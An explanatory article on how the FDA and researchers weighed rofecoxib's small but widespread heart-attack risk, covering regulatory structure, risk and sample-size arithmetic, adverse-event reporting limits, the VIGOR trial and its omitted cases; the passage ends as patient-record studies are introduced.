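# How drug regulators weighed small risk increases against mass exposure in the rofecoxib (Vioxx) withdrawal

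## The drug, its regulators and the basic measures of risk

Rofecoxib (brand name Vioxx) was a prescription painkiller that the American company Merck & Co. sold from May 1999 until September 2004, largely to people with arthritis. It raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking rofecoxib could not tell whether the drug had caused it. But tens of millions of people took the drug, and by one widely cited estimate it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck withdrew it after a trial called APPROVe found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among users as among people on placebo (a dummy pill). An earlier trial, VIGOR, had also suggested a higher risk in 2000.

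In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines and monitors them afterwards. For rofecoxib, its officials had to weigh a harm that was small for most users, but large for the country as a whole, against pain relief and the prospect of fewer bleeding ulcers.

### How COX-2 inhibitors work

Rofecoxib is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme that makes signalling chemicals called prostaglandins. The enzyme has two forms. COX-2 makes prostaglandins that cause pain and swelling, while COX-1 makes others that protect the stomach lining. The older NSAIDs block both, so they relieve pain but also weaken the stomach's defences. People who take NSAIDs for months or years risk ulcers, some of which bleed and a few of which are fatal. Blocking COX-1 also slows blood clotting, which can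 worsen bleeding from an ulcer.

The reasoning behind the COX-2 inhibitors was that a drug that blocked COX-2 and spared COX-1 should give the same pain relief with much less damage to the stomach. Celecoxib (Celebrex) reached the American market first and rofecoxib second.

The leading explanation of the heart risk starts from the same selectivity. Karha and Topol (2004), two cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, described it in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which causes them to clump together. COX-2 produces prostacyclin, which keeps platelets apart and widens the blood vessels. A COX-2 inhibitor lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so clots become more likely.

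The FDA was not convinced that selectivity for COX-2 caused the excess heart risk. In an April 2005 memorandum, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, two of its senior officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), accepted that rofecoxib was riskier than placebo but wrote that the evidence raised "serious questions" about this explanation. Large trials had not shown a difference in heart risk between COX-2 inhibitors and the older NSAIDs ibuprofen and diclofenac. Low-dose aspirin, which blocks COX-1 and so should have restored the balance, had not removed the excess risk in several studies that allowed a check. Later research has mostly favoured the loss of prostacyclin as the cause. This conflicts less with their memorandum than it may seem to, because the older NSAIDs also block COX-2.

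### Approval and use

The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999 for the symptoms of osteoarthritis, acute pain in adults and menstrual pain. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, described the process to senators in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004). The FDA gave the drug a faster, six-month priority review because it might cause fewer stomach complications. A committee of outside arthritis experts discussed the drug on 20 April 1999. The safety database included about 5,000 patients who had taken rofecoxib and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes.

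The case for rofecoxib was that it was safer for the stomach, not that it relieved pain better. The Pink Sheet's *Merck Vioxx*, a 1999 trade report, described 25 mg of rofecoxib once a day as equivalent to 800 mg of ibuprofen three times a day in treating osteoarthritis. The evidence on stomach safety came from endoscopy, in which doctors pass a camera down the throat to look for ulcers. They found significantly fewer with rofecoxib than with ibuprofen. Ulcers seen on endoscopy do not always bleed, so Merck ran the VIGOR trial after approval partly to learn whether the drug also prevented serious complications.

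Merck's briefing document for an FDA meeting, *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), lists a rofecoxib dose of 12.5 to 25 mg a day for long-term use in osteoarthritis. The dose for acute and menstrual pain was 50 mg a day, which the supporting studies had tested for up to five days.

Vioxx's first label carried no heart warning. Kweder told another Senate committee that the FDA's medical reviewers had looked hard for heart problems before approval, because test-tube data had suggested they were possible, but had found none (*FDA's Drug Approval Process*, 2005).

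Sales grew quickly. IMS Health, a company that tracks prescriptions, estimated that American pharmacies dispensed 106.7 million prescriptions for rofecoxib between 1999 and September 2004, about 18% of them for the high dose. *Failing the Public Health* (2004), an article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, reported that more than 80 million patients worldwide had taken the drug by the time Merck withdrew it, and that annual sales had passed $2.5 billion. It called this the largest withdrawal of a prescription drug in history. The Senate Finance Committee cited 20 million American users. If that is about right, the average American user filled about five prescriptions, though use ranged from a week after dental surgery to every day for four years.

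At the 2005 hearing, Senator Edward Kennedy asked Kweder why so many people took a drug that worked no better than ibuprofen. She answered that patients needed only one or two doses a day, that doctors and patients hoped for less stomach upset and tended to assume that newer drugs were better, and that the companies had marketed these drugs heavily to both groups.

### Who could act before 2007

Two offices in the FDA's drug centre monitored medicines already on sale, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and decided how to respond to safety problems found afterwards. The Office of Drug Safety analysed side-effect reports and studied patient records, but it could only advise. Its managers did not systematically track what became of its recommendations.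 The office and its predecessors had had eight directors in ten years. In fiscal year 2005 the Office of New Drugs spent $110.6 million, while the Office of Drug Safety had about $27 million, judging by budget figures the FDA gave the Senate.

The office that had approved a drug also judged whether it should stay on the market. Kweder defended keeping both offices in one centre by arguing that nobody can sensibly judge a drug's risks without considering its benefits. That is a reasonable argument for having the two offices talk to each other, but not for giving only one of them the power to act.

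The FDA's power over a company also weakened once it approved a drug. Before approval, companies had every reason to do what the agency asked, because it could delay or refuse the licence. After approval, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), an expert review that the FDA had requested, the agency could not on its own authority change a label, add a boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or restrict marketing. In most cases it also could not compel a company to run a new study. It could move to withdraw approval, but quick removal required proof of an "imminent hazard" to public health, a high standard, so it usually negotiated with the company instead.

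Adding the heart findings from VIGOR to the rofecoxib label took more than a year. Kweder told the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions that the FDA had to bargain with Merck over the wording and placement of the findings. Merck rejected many of the FDA's proposals, and the FDA rejected most of Merck's. Kweder called the delay a lapse but said that most label changes went through much faster. The FDA could also issue public health advisories, which didn't need a company's consent.

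The FDA usually got a drug off the market by persuading its maker to withdraw it. Kweder called the agency's formal withdrawal power "convoluted" but said that the FDA rarely needed it, because a company could hardly keep selling a product once the agency had said publicly that it should be withdrawn. The FDA did not need that power for valdecoxib (Bextra), the next COX-2 inhibitor to leave the market. On 6 April 2005, Jenkins and Seligman recommended that the FDA ask Pfizer to withdraw the drug voluntarily and, if Pfizer refused, begin formal proceedings with a notice offering the company a hearing. Pfizer withdrew it the next day, according to a CBS News chronology. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on its own initiative. It asked the FDA for a meeting on 27 September 2004, and at that meeting the next day it told the agency that it had decided to take the drug off the market.

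These arrangements lasted until September 2007, when, as the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, later recorded, a new law gave the FDA further authority over drug safety. The main dates are these:

- May 1999: the FDA approves rofecoxib.
- November 2000: the VIGOR results appear in a medical journal.
- February 2001: outside advisers to the FDA discuss VIGOR.
- April 2002: the FDA approves a label that describes the heart findings.
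- 30 September 2004: Merck withdraws rofecoxib worldwide.
- 16–18 February 2005: two FDA advisory committees review the heart risks of COX-2 inhibitors and other NSAIDs.
- 7 April 2005: Pfizer withdraws valdecoxib at the FDA's request.
- September 2007: the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act becomes law.

### How to measure a small risk

Arguments about rofecoxib turn on a handful of measures, and an invented drug is the easiest way to introduce them.

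Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people of a certain age who do not take the drug have a heart attack in a year. Researchers write this background rate as 10 events per 1,000 person-years. A person-year is one person followed for one year, or ten people followed for a tenth of a year each. With this unit, researchers can combine data from patients who took a drug for very different lengths of time.

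Now suppose that users of the drug have 13 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. The relative risk is the users' rate divided by the rate in the comparison group, here 13/10, or 1.3. The absolute excess risk is the difference between the two rates, 3 per 1,000 person-years. Either can be worked out from the other once the background rate is known:

absolute excess risk = background rate × (relative risk − 1) = 10 × 0.3 = 3 per 1,000 person-years

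Excess cases are the heart attacks that would not have happened without the drug. Their number is the absolute excess risk multiplied by exposure, the total person-years of use. A single user's chance of a heart attack in a given year rises from 1.0% to 1.3%.

A study of the drug would estimate these true rates by counting events, which vary by chance. A confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the same study were repeated many times. If the interval for a relative risk includes 1, the study has not ruled out that the drug makes no difference. The table gives the expected counts for two groups of users, with the interval that would result from comparing each group with an equally large group of non-users.

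| Users, each for one year | Heart attacks expected without the drug | Heart attacks with the drug | Excess cases | 95% confidence interval for the relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 0.57 to 2.96 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 130,000 | 30,000 | 1.29 to 1.31 |

With 1,000 users, the drug's effect on heart attacks is undetectable. A count that averages 10 a year will often come out at 7 or 13 by chance, and the confidence interval includes both a 40% reduction in heart attacks and a near tripling. With 10 million users and the same risk to each person, the drug causes 30,000 heart attacks.

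The number of excess cases depends on the background rate and the duration of use as much as on the relative risk. If the 10 million users were younger people with a background rate of 1 per 1,000 person-years, a relative risk of 1.3 would mean 3,000 excess cases instead of 30,000. If the 10 million older users each took the drug for only a tenth of a year, their exposure would total 1 million person-years and the excess would again be 3,000, provided that the risk builds up evenly from the first day of use. Whether rofecoxib's risk did so became a point of dispute.

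Trial reports often give a hazard ratio instead of a relative risk. Jenkins and Seligman explain in their footnotes that a relative risk, as they use the term, compares the share of people in each group who had an event by the end of the study, while a hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occurred over time. The two figures are similar when events are uncommon and both groups are followed for the same period.

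A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If the 10 million users were older or sicker than the people in the comparison group, the interval would be very narrow but centred on the wrong number. Trials deal with this by assigning patients at random to the drug or the comparator, but trials are expensive, and few enrol more than several thousand people.

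## Why approval trials and side-effect reports could not show the risk

A six-week trial of a few hundred patients is enough to show that a drug relieves arthritis pain. Bruce Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the Senate Finance Committee that such a trial is far too small to show how a drug affects the risk of heart attack. Measuring that effect often takes thousands of patients and several years, because most people in a trial never have a heart attack and so add almost nothing to the comparison.

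### How many heart attacks a trial needs

Suppose a trial assigns equal numbers of people to a drug and to placebo. If the drug has no effect on the heart, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group. If the drug doubles the risk, about two out of three heart attacks will occur in the drug group, and a fairly small number of heart attacks will reveal the difference. At a relative risk of 1.3, the share is about 13 out of 23, or 57%, and it takes a very large number of heart attacks to distinguish that from 50%.

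Statisticians calculate the total number of events that the two groups must produce between them as follows:

events needed = 4 × (zα + zβ)² / (ln RR)²

RR is the true relative risk and ln is the natural logarithm. zα sets how strict the test is. It is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. zβ sets the power, the chance that the trial will detect a real effect of the stated size. It is 1.28 for 90% power. The formula goes back to papers Schoenfeld published in 1981 and 1983. Once the significance level and power are fixed, the number of events needed depends only on the size of the effect (*Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events*, 2026).

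When D events split about evenly between two groups, the logarithm of the observed relative risk (RR) has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 2/√D. For 90% of trials to reach significance, the true ln RR must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero. Setting ln RR equal to 3.24 × 2/√D and solving for D gives the formula.

The trial must record 88 heart attacks to detect a relative risk of 2 (about 42 divided by 0.48), and 611 to detect a relative risk of 1.3 (about 42 divided by 0.069).

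Dividing these numbers of heart attacks by the average rate across the two groups gives the person-years needed to observe them. At a background rate of 10 per 1,000 person-years and a relative risk of 2, the groups have rates of 10 and 20, which average 15, so 88 heart attacks take about 5,900 person-years. At a relative risk of 1.3, the average is 11.5, and 611 heart attacks take about 53,000 person-years, or more than 13,000 people followed for four years.

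| True relative risk | Heart attacks needed | Person-years at a background rate of 10 per 1,000 | Person-years at a background rate of 1.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 5,900 | 39,000 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 20,500 | 137,000 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 53,000 | 354,000 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 441,000 | 2.9 million |

The lower background rate in the table is realistic. Patients who took naproxen in the VIGOR trial had 1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years. According to Psaty, naproxen users in the community had 11.6, about eight times as many. VIGOR excluded people who had recently had heart trouble or who took aspirin to prevent it, and many pre-approval trials also excluded aspirin users. Healthier volunteers have fewer heart attacks, so a trial needs many more volunteers to detect the same relative risk.

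### What the approval trials could rule out

The trials Merck submitted for approval were much smaller than this. Psaty's figures come from the FDA medical officer's review, which covered 58 studies and 5,771 patients. Of these patients, 3,629 took rofecoxib, fewer than the 5,000 or so Kweder mentioned, and most took it briefly. Only 371 had taken 12.5 mg a day for more than a year, and 381 had taken 25 mg. Another 272 had taken 50 mg for at least six months.

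The approval trials provided roughly 1,200 person-years on rofecoxib, counting one year for each patient in the year-long groups, half a year for the 50 mg group and six weeks for everyone else. The true figure was somewhat higher because some patients stayed on the drug longer. But at a background rate of 10 events per 1,000 person-years, a trial would need about 2,900 person-years on the drug to detect a doubling of risk and about 27,000 to detect a 30% increase, with as many again on placebo.

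Merck's testing before approval was not unusually limited. Before 2008, a new diabetes drug usually had to be tested in 300 to 600 patients treated for six months and 100 treated for a year, according to slides on the history of diabetes trials from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020). Patients may take diabetes drugs for decades, as they may arthritis drugs.

The FDA's medical officer noticed that in the six-week studies, 12 of the 1,631 patients taking at least 12.5 mg of rofecoxib a day had a cardiovascular event (0.74%), compared with 1 of the 412 on placebo (0.24%). The rate was three times as high on rofecoxib, but there were only 13 events, and four fifths of the patients were taking the drug. Even if rofecoxib did not affect cardiovascular risk, there was about a 23% chance that at least 12 of the 13 events would occur in the rofecoxib group. The officer concluded that it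 was impossible to say with complete certainty whether the drug raised the risk, and that a larger database was needed to find out. The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reported that the medical reviewers also had trouble because doses and lengths of treatment varied so much.

Kweder said the safety database showed no increase in risk. It showed no statistically significant increase, but it was too small to show one unless the drug had been extremely dangerous. Six-week studies would also miss any harm that takes months to develop, however many patients they enrolled.

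Trials of this size are better at detecting harms that almost never occur on their own, such as acute liver failure. If a reaction affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n users has it is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So researchers who see no cases among n patients can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no cases among 3,629 patients, the limit is about 1 in 1,200. For a reaction that appears only after a year of treatment, only the 752 patients who took one of the two lower doses for that long count, and the limit rises to about 1 in 250.

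The rule is no help with heart attacks, because some patients will have them anyway. If all 3,629 patients had taken rofecoxib for a full year and it had caused liver failure in 3 of every 1,000, there would have been about 11 cases. Doctors would expect hardly any, so reviewers would have noticed. If it had instead caused 3 extra heart attacks per 1,000, on top of a background rate of 10 per 1,000, the same patients would have had about 47 heart attacks instead of the expected 36. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the drug group and an equally large placebo group nearly one time in four.

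Approval trials give limited protection even against rare reactions. A reaction affecting just under 1 in 1,200 users would still mean some 16,000 cases among 20 million users. Regulators therefore rely on reports from doctors and patients to find rare harms after approval.

### Why an extra heart attack prompts no report

The FDA collects side-effect reports through its MedWatch programme. Doctors and patients may choose to report a suspected side effect, and companies must pass on the ones they hear about. Once a drug is on sale, having too few users is no longer an obstacle, but a case reaches the FDA only if somebody suspects the drug and reports it.

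When a 68-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack after four months on rofecoxib, the doctor sees a familiar illness in a patient of the usual age, who may well smoke or have high blood pressure. Nothing about the heart attack suggests that a painkiller caused it. The arthritis is another possible explanation, because the rheumatic diseases for which doctors prescribe COX-2 inhibitors themselves raise the risk of heart disease (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*).

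The doctor's wider experience is no more informative. Among 50 such patients, at a background rate of 10 per 1,000 a year, a doctor would expect one heart attack every two years. A relative risk of 1.3 would add about one more every seven years. A doctor who blamed the drug for any one heart attack would usually be wrong, because 10 of every 13 heart attacks among users would have happened anyway. Even at a relative risk of 2, half would have happened without the drug.

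*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. The effort of filing a report seems to be a large part of the reason. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet* describes a system that a team at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built in 2010 to send reports to the FDA automatically from doctors' electronic notes. With it, 26 clinicians who had filed no reports in the previous year filed 217 in five months.

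The FDA's analysts cannot easily compare heart attack rates, because they have no reliable count of the people taking the drug and nobody sends in reports about heart attacks in people who take nothing. If 100,000 people take a drug for a year and have 1,300 heart attacks instead of 1,000, and doctors report 1% of them, the FDA receives 13 reports instead of 10. It would also receive 13 if the drug were harmless and doctors reported 1.3%.

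Because these counts are missing, analysts check whether heart attacks make up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all drugs. The result depends on who takes the drug, since older patients have more heart attacks whatever they take, and on what doctors have recently read about the drug.

Patadia and colleagues reconstructed how this method would have performed in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international collection of reports. The first report of a heart attack that named rofecoxib as the suspected cause came in the last quarter of 2003. The statistical signal crossed the usual threshold, roughly twice the expected share, in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. By the third quarter of 2006 it had reached 48 times the expected share, although nobody was taking rofecoxib any more. Of the 2,422 reports in the database,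 93% concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, which publicity and perhaps lawyers had prompted people to report.

The reconstruction probably makes doctors look slower than they were. Its published search terms include "acute myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction", so it may have missed earlier reports. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large proportion of the FDA's rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards, and that most reports before the publication of VIGOR came from physicians. So some doctors suspected the drug early. After VIGOR, physicians' reports held steady while lawyers' reports multiplied. Across all reports, heart attacks appeared about 18 times as often as expected, but no trial found a relative risk near 18 or 48. News and lawsuits affect this measure so strongly that it cannot distinguish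 a relative risk of 1.3 from 1.

The FDA accepted this in 2005, when Jenkins and Seligman wrote that small increases in common adverse events are "impossible to detect from spontaneous reporting systems". They were explaining why decades of use could not show that older painkillers such as ibuprofen were safe for the heart. Jeffrey Drazen (2005) argued in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reports can detect rare events such as liver failure, but an increase in a common event does far more damage to public health.

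The reporting system worked much better for valdecoxib's effect on the skin. In Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin blisters and peels. Only a few people per million develop these conditions each year, and doctors know that medicines are a common cause, so a doctor who sees a case asks what the patient has been taking. By April 2005 the FDA had received seven reports of deaths from serious skin reactions in people who had taken valdecoxib, and Jenkins and Seligman judged that the reporting rate for such reactions was higher than for other COX-2 inhibitors. Those reports helped persuade the FDA to seek the drug's withdrawal. *Research progress on potential high-risk drugs for Stevens-Johnson syndrome* describes a later analysis of the FDA's database, which found that the two conditions accounted for 10.7% of all reports on valdecoxib, the highest share among comparable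 drugs. Valdecoxib also raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, but that evidence came from trials in patients recovering from heart surgery.

### Graham's objection to the 95% standard

David Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, argued that the FDA made this problem worse by demanding too much proof. Graham was associate director for science and medicine in the agency's Office of Drug Safety, and he became worried about rofecoxib when the VIGOR results appeared in 2000. He told senators that a national disaster required three conditions: millions of people would take the drug, the illness it might cause was already common, and the drug raised the risk of that illness by even a fairly small amount. Everyone knew in 2000 that the first two conditions were present, and only the size of the risk increase was in doubt.

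When more people take a drug, a small increase in risk harms more of them, but a trial is no better able to detect it. Detecting a 30% increase takes 611 heart attacks in a trial, whether ten thousand or ten million people will take the drug.

When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it usually requires 95% confidence that the drug works. Graham accepted that standard because it protects patients from useless medicines. He objected that the FDA applied the same standard to harm after approval, treating a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Uncertainty after approval therefore worked against patients. He compared this to calling a pistol with 100 chambers unloaded because it held only 90 bullets, and pointed out that people take an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain.

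Both comparisons wrongly treat statistical confidence as the probability that the drug is harmful. A harmless drug would produce a result significant at the 5% level in fewer than 5% of studies. The probability that the drug is harmful also depends on how plausible the harm was before the study.

His objection holds up better in terms of statistical power. A trial with 5,900 person-years has a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of risk, but only a 19% chance of reaching significance if the drug raises the risk by 30%. A regulator who waits for a significant result will miss that smaller increase about four times out of five, while wrongly concluding that a harmless drug is risky only once in 40 times. That balance of errors is hard to justify for a drug with millions of users and several alternatives.

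### The cost of false alarms

One objection to weaker standards is that they produce more false alarms, which also harm patients. If the FDA drives a harmless drug off the market, some patients lose the pain relief that suited them and others switch to a drug whose risks may be just as high. Jenkins and Seligman warned in a memorandum that mistaken conclusions could damage public health, and that patients who moved from a COX-2 inhibitor to an older NSAID would not necessarily escape the heart risk. But they also wrote that the FDA could not wait years for definitive data before acting.

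False alarms accumulate quickly when a regulator screens many drugs. Suppose it checks 200 drugs for 10 possible harms each, which makes 2,000 combinations. Suppose also that 40 of the harms are real, each with a relative risk of 1.3, and that the background rate is always 10 per 1,000. Under the usual standard, 2.5% of the harmless combinations will show a significant increase by chance. Under a relaxed standard, closer to Graham's umbrella, the regulator acts on any increase that chance would produce less than 20% of the time.

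| Data for each question | Standard | Real harms found, out of 40 | False alarms, out of 1,960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,900 person-years | usual | 8 | 49 |
| 5,900 person-years | relaxed | 24 | 392 |
| 53,000 person-years | usual | 36 | 49 |

Relaxing the standard finds 16 more real harms but adds 343 false alarms, so only about 6% of the alarms are correct. Collecting nine times as much data finds 28 more real harms and adds no false alarms. These counts include only errors due to chance. In patient records, differences between users and non-users would add more false alarms. Kweder said the FDA relied on long placebo-controlled trials to settle the question about rofecoxib because smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and other strong causes of heart disease are difficult to account for in patient records.

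Unlike the 2,000 blind guesses in the screening example, the suspicion about rofecoxib had some evidence behind it. By April 1998, Psaty testified, Merck's scientists knew of evidence that drugs of this kind reduced prostacyclin, and the six-week studies had pointed the same way. Suppose an expert who knew this had given even odds that the drug raised the risk by 30%. If a study of 5,900 person-years had then produced an alarm under the relaxed standard, the odds would have risen to about 3 to 1, or 75%. That is a much better basis for a warning than the 6% in the screening example, though it might still be too weak to justify a withdrawal.

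It would certainly have justified a trial. The history of cholesterol drugs suggests that the very large studies needed to prove harm with 95% certainty were feasible, although Graham told senators they "can't be done". An early cholesterol drug, clofibrate, reduced heart attacks but raised the death rate. Psaty credited that experience with making the FDA insist on large, long trials of the statins that followed, and the companies ran them. He also pointed to a trial of lumiracoxib, a newer COX-2 inhibitor, which according to Jenkins and Seligman lasted a year and had about 18,000 patients. But, as Drazen complained, nobody started a randomised trial mainly to test rofecoxib or celecoxib for harm to the heart before Merck withdrew rofecoxib. The manufacturers instead tested the two drugs for new uses, such as preventing polyps in the colon, and monitored heart attacks and strokes during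 those trials.

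## How trials and patient records revealed the risk

Merck's study 090 gave an early hint of cardiovascular risk. The six-week trial compared 12.5 mg of rofecoxib a day with nabumetone, an older NSAID, and placebo in 978 people with osteoarthritis of the knee. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001), a review by three Cleveland Clinic cardiologists, reports serious cardiovascular events in six of the 390 patients on rofecoxib, two of the 392 on nabumetone and one of the 196 on placebo. If rofecoxib had no effect on cardiovascular risk, six or more of the nine events would still occur in its group about 10% of the time. Study 085, a trial of the same design with 1,042 patients, had only three events, one of them on rofecoxib. With the two trials combined, chance alone would put at least seven of the 12 events in the rofecoxib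 groups about 16% of the time.

Nine events were too few to act on, but they happened within six weeks and at the lowest recommended dose. Both details mattered later, when Merck argued that the drug was safe for the first 18 months.

### VIGOR

VIGOR was far larger. Between January 1999 and March 2000, Merck enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and assigned them to either 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The trial had no placebo group, and half of the participants were followed for nine months or more. Merck used the results to apply for approval in rheumatoid arthritis, as Berman (2021) recounts in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*.

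Merck designed the VIGOR trial to test whether rofecoxib caused less stomach harm than naproxen. The two drugs worked equally well against arthritis, and patients taking rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach events, according to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*.

However, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, over almost identical amounts of follow-up (2,698 and 2,699 person-years). That is 7.4 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years against 1.5, a relative risk of 5.00. Because there were only 24 heart attacks in all, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.68 to 20.13. These figures come from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), a notice by editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial.

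A committee of outside doctors reviewed 98 possible cardiovascular cases without knowing which drug each patient had taken. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the committee confirmed thrombotic events in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00). Event rates in the two groups began to diverge after about a month.

Chance was therefore an unlikely explanation. But a trial that compares two active drugs can't show which one caused a difference. Rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, naproxen might prevent them, or both might be true. If rofecoxib did cause heart attacks, it might do so only at the 50 mg dose.

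### The claim that naproxen protects the heart

The VIGOR paper presented the result as a reduction in heart attacks among patients on naproxen. This explanation was credible because aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from clumping, and naproxen performed similarly in laboratory tests. It inhibited clumping by 93%, compared with 92% for low-dose aspirin, about 80% for ibuprofen and about 40% for diclofenac. Another NSAID, flurbiprofen, had cut heart attacks by 70% compared with placebo in one trial.

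Merck also wrote in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), a briefing document for the FDA's advisers, that its large studies comparing rofecoxib with placebo, or with NSAIDs other than naproxen, had shown no discernible difference in heart risk. If rofecoxib looked dangerous only in comparison with naproxen, a natural explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

The claim can be checked with simple arithmetic. If rofecoxib has no effect on the heart, its users have heart attacks at the same rate as people on placebo. The whole gap must then come from naproxen:

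required reduction from naproxen = 1 − 1/RR

For naproxen's protection alone to explain the difference in risk between it and rofecoxib, naproxen would have to prevent 58% of confirmed thrombotic events, where the relative risk was 2.38, and 80% of heart attacks, where it was 5. An FDA medical officer calculated the 58% figure at the time. According to the consumer guide Worst Pills, Best Pills, the officer noted that aspirin reduces cardiovascular events by only 25% to 30%, that its effect on platelets is permanent while naproxen's wears off, and that no study had shown naproxen to prevent such events.

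So naproxen would have had to be about twice as effective as aspirin. At the lower end of the confidence interval, a relative risk of 1.39, the required reduction is 28%, which is what aspirin achieves. An aspirin-like benefit combined with a large chance effect could therefore just about have produced the difference in thrombotic events. For heart attacks, the same calculation gives a required reduction of 40%.

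VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared its rofecoxib patients with 23,407 people who had received placebo in four trials of aspirin. Each year, 0.74% of the rofecoxib patients had a heart attack, compared with 0.52% of the placebo group, which suggested that rofecoxib itself was harmful. The comparison is weak, as they partly conceded, because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which raises the risk of heart attack, and the aspirin trials had recruited quite different people. The same comparison also implies that naproxen has an implausibly large protective effect, since the rate in VIGOR's naproxen group was about 0.15%, less than a third of the placebo rate.

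The CLASS trial of celecoxib was also ambiguous. Celecoxib users had no significant excess of cardiovascular events over people taking ibuprofen or diclofenac, but their heart attack rate, 0.80% a year, was about the same as that of rofecoxib users in VIGOR. Merck's explanation was that naproxen, the comparison drug in VIGOR, protected the heart. However, the same pattern would appear if ibuprofen and diclofenac also raised the risk somewhat, and diclofenac in particular blocks COX-2 strongly while having little effect on platelets.

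Patient records eventually supplied better evidence about naproxen's effect. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) combined 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a relative risk of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99), a reduction of 14%. Studies funded by Merck tended to find more protection than the others. A modest benefit from naproxen remained possible, but a 14% reduction would explain very little of the VIGOR result. Adjusting for it would lower rofecoxib's relative risk from 2.38 to about 2.0 for thrombotic events and from 5.0 to 4.3 for heart attacks.

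### The three missing heart attacks

The published VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. It gave only percentages, which were based on 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the comparison group, a relative risk of 4.25. The full count for the rofecoxib group was 20.

The journal's editors learned of the three cases in 2001, when the FDA released updated data, and assumed the cases had come to light too late for the paper. CMAJ reported that a Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000 emerged in a lawsuit in November 2005. It indicated that at least two of the paper's authors had known about all 20 heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and before they submitted the first of two revisions. Curfman and colleagues also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its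 first submission. They wrote that this called the integrity of the paper's heart data into question, and asked for a correction.

The VIGOR authors denied doing anything wrong. Thomas Schnitzer, a VIGOR investigator whom Pharm Exec interviewed about the affair, was among those who signed a reply. They argued that the three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date for counting cardiovascular events, which the analysis plan had fixed in advance, and that adding cases after seeing the results would have been improper. The editors did not accept this defence. The cut-off for heart attacks was 10 February 2000, about a month before the one for stomach events, so Merck had kept counting the drug's benefits after it stopped counting this harm, and the paper did not disclose the difference.

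Choosing an earlier cut-off date for the harms than for the benefits is not good practice, though sticking to a set date normally is. A footnote would have dealt with the problem.

The omission changed the numbers less than the dispute might suggest. The extra weeks added about 383 person-years to each group. At the earlier rates, that would mean roughly three more heart attacks on rofecoxib and one more on naproxen, and the actual numbers were three and none. The published relative risk of 4.25 was already alarming. The omission did more to support one of the paper's reassuring conclusions, that the excess was concentrated in the few patients with a history of heart disease or stroke, who should have been taking aspirin anyway. Among the other patients, the published data implied 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The full data implied 12 and 4, a relative risk of 3.00 (0.91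 to 12.78). Neither set of data included enough heart attacks to show that rofecoxib was safe for these patients.

### What patient records added

By then, millions of people were taking rofecoxib outside trials, and health insurers had records of their prescriptions and hospital admissions. These records cover far more people than any trial, including the old and the sick. But doctors choose who gets which drug, so patients on different drugs may differ in other ways, and researchers can adjust only for the differences that were recorded.

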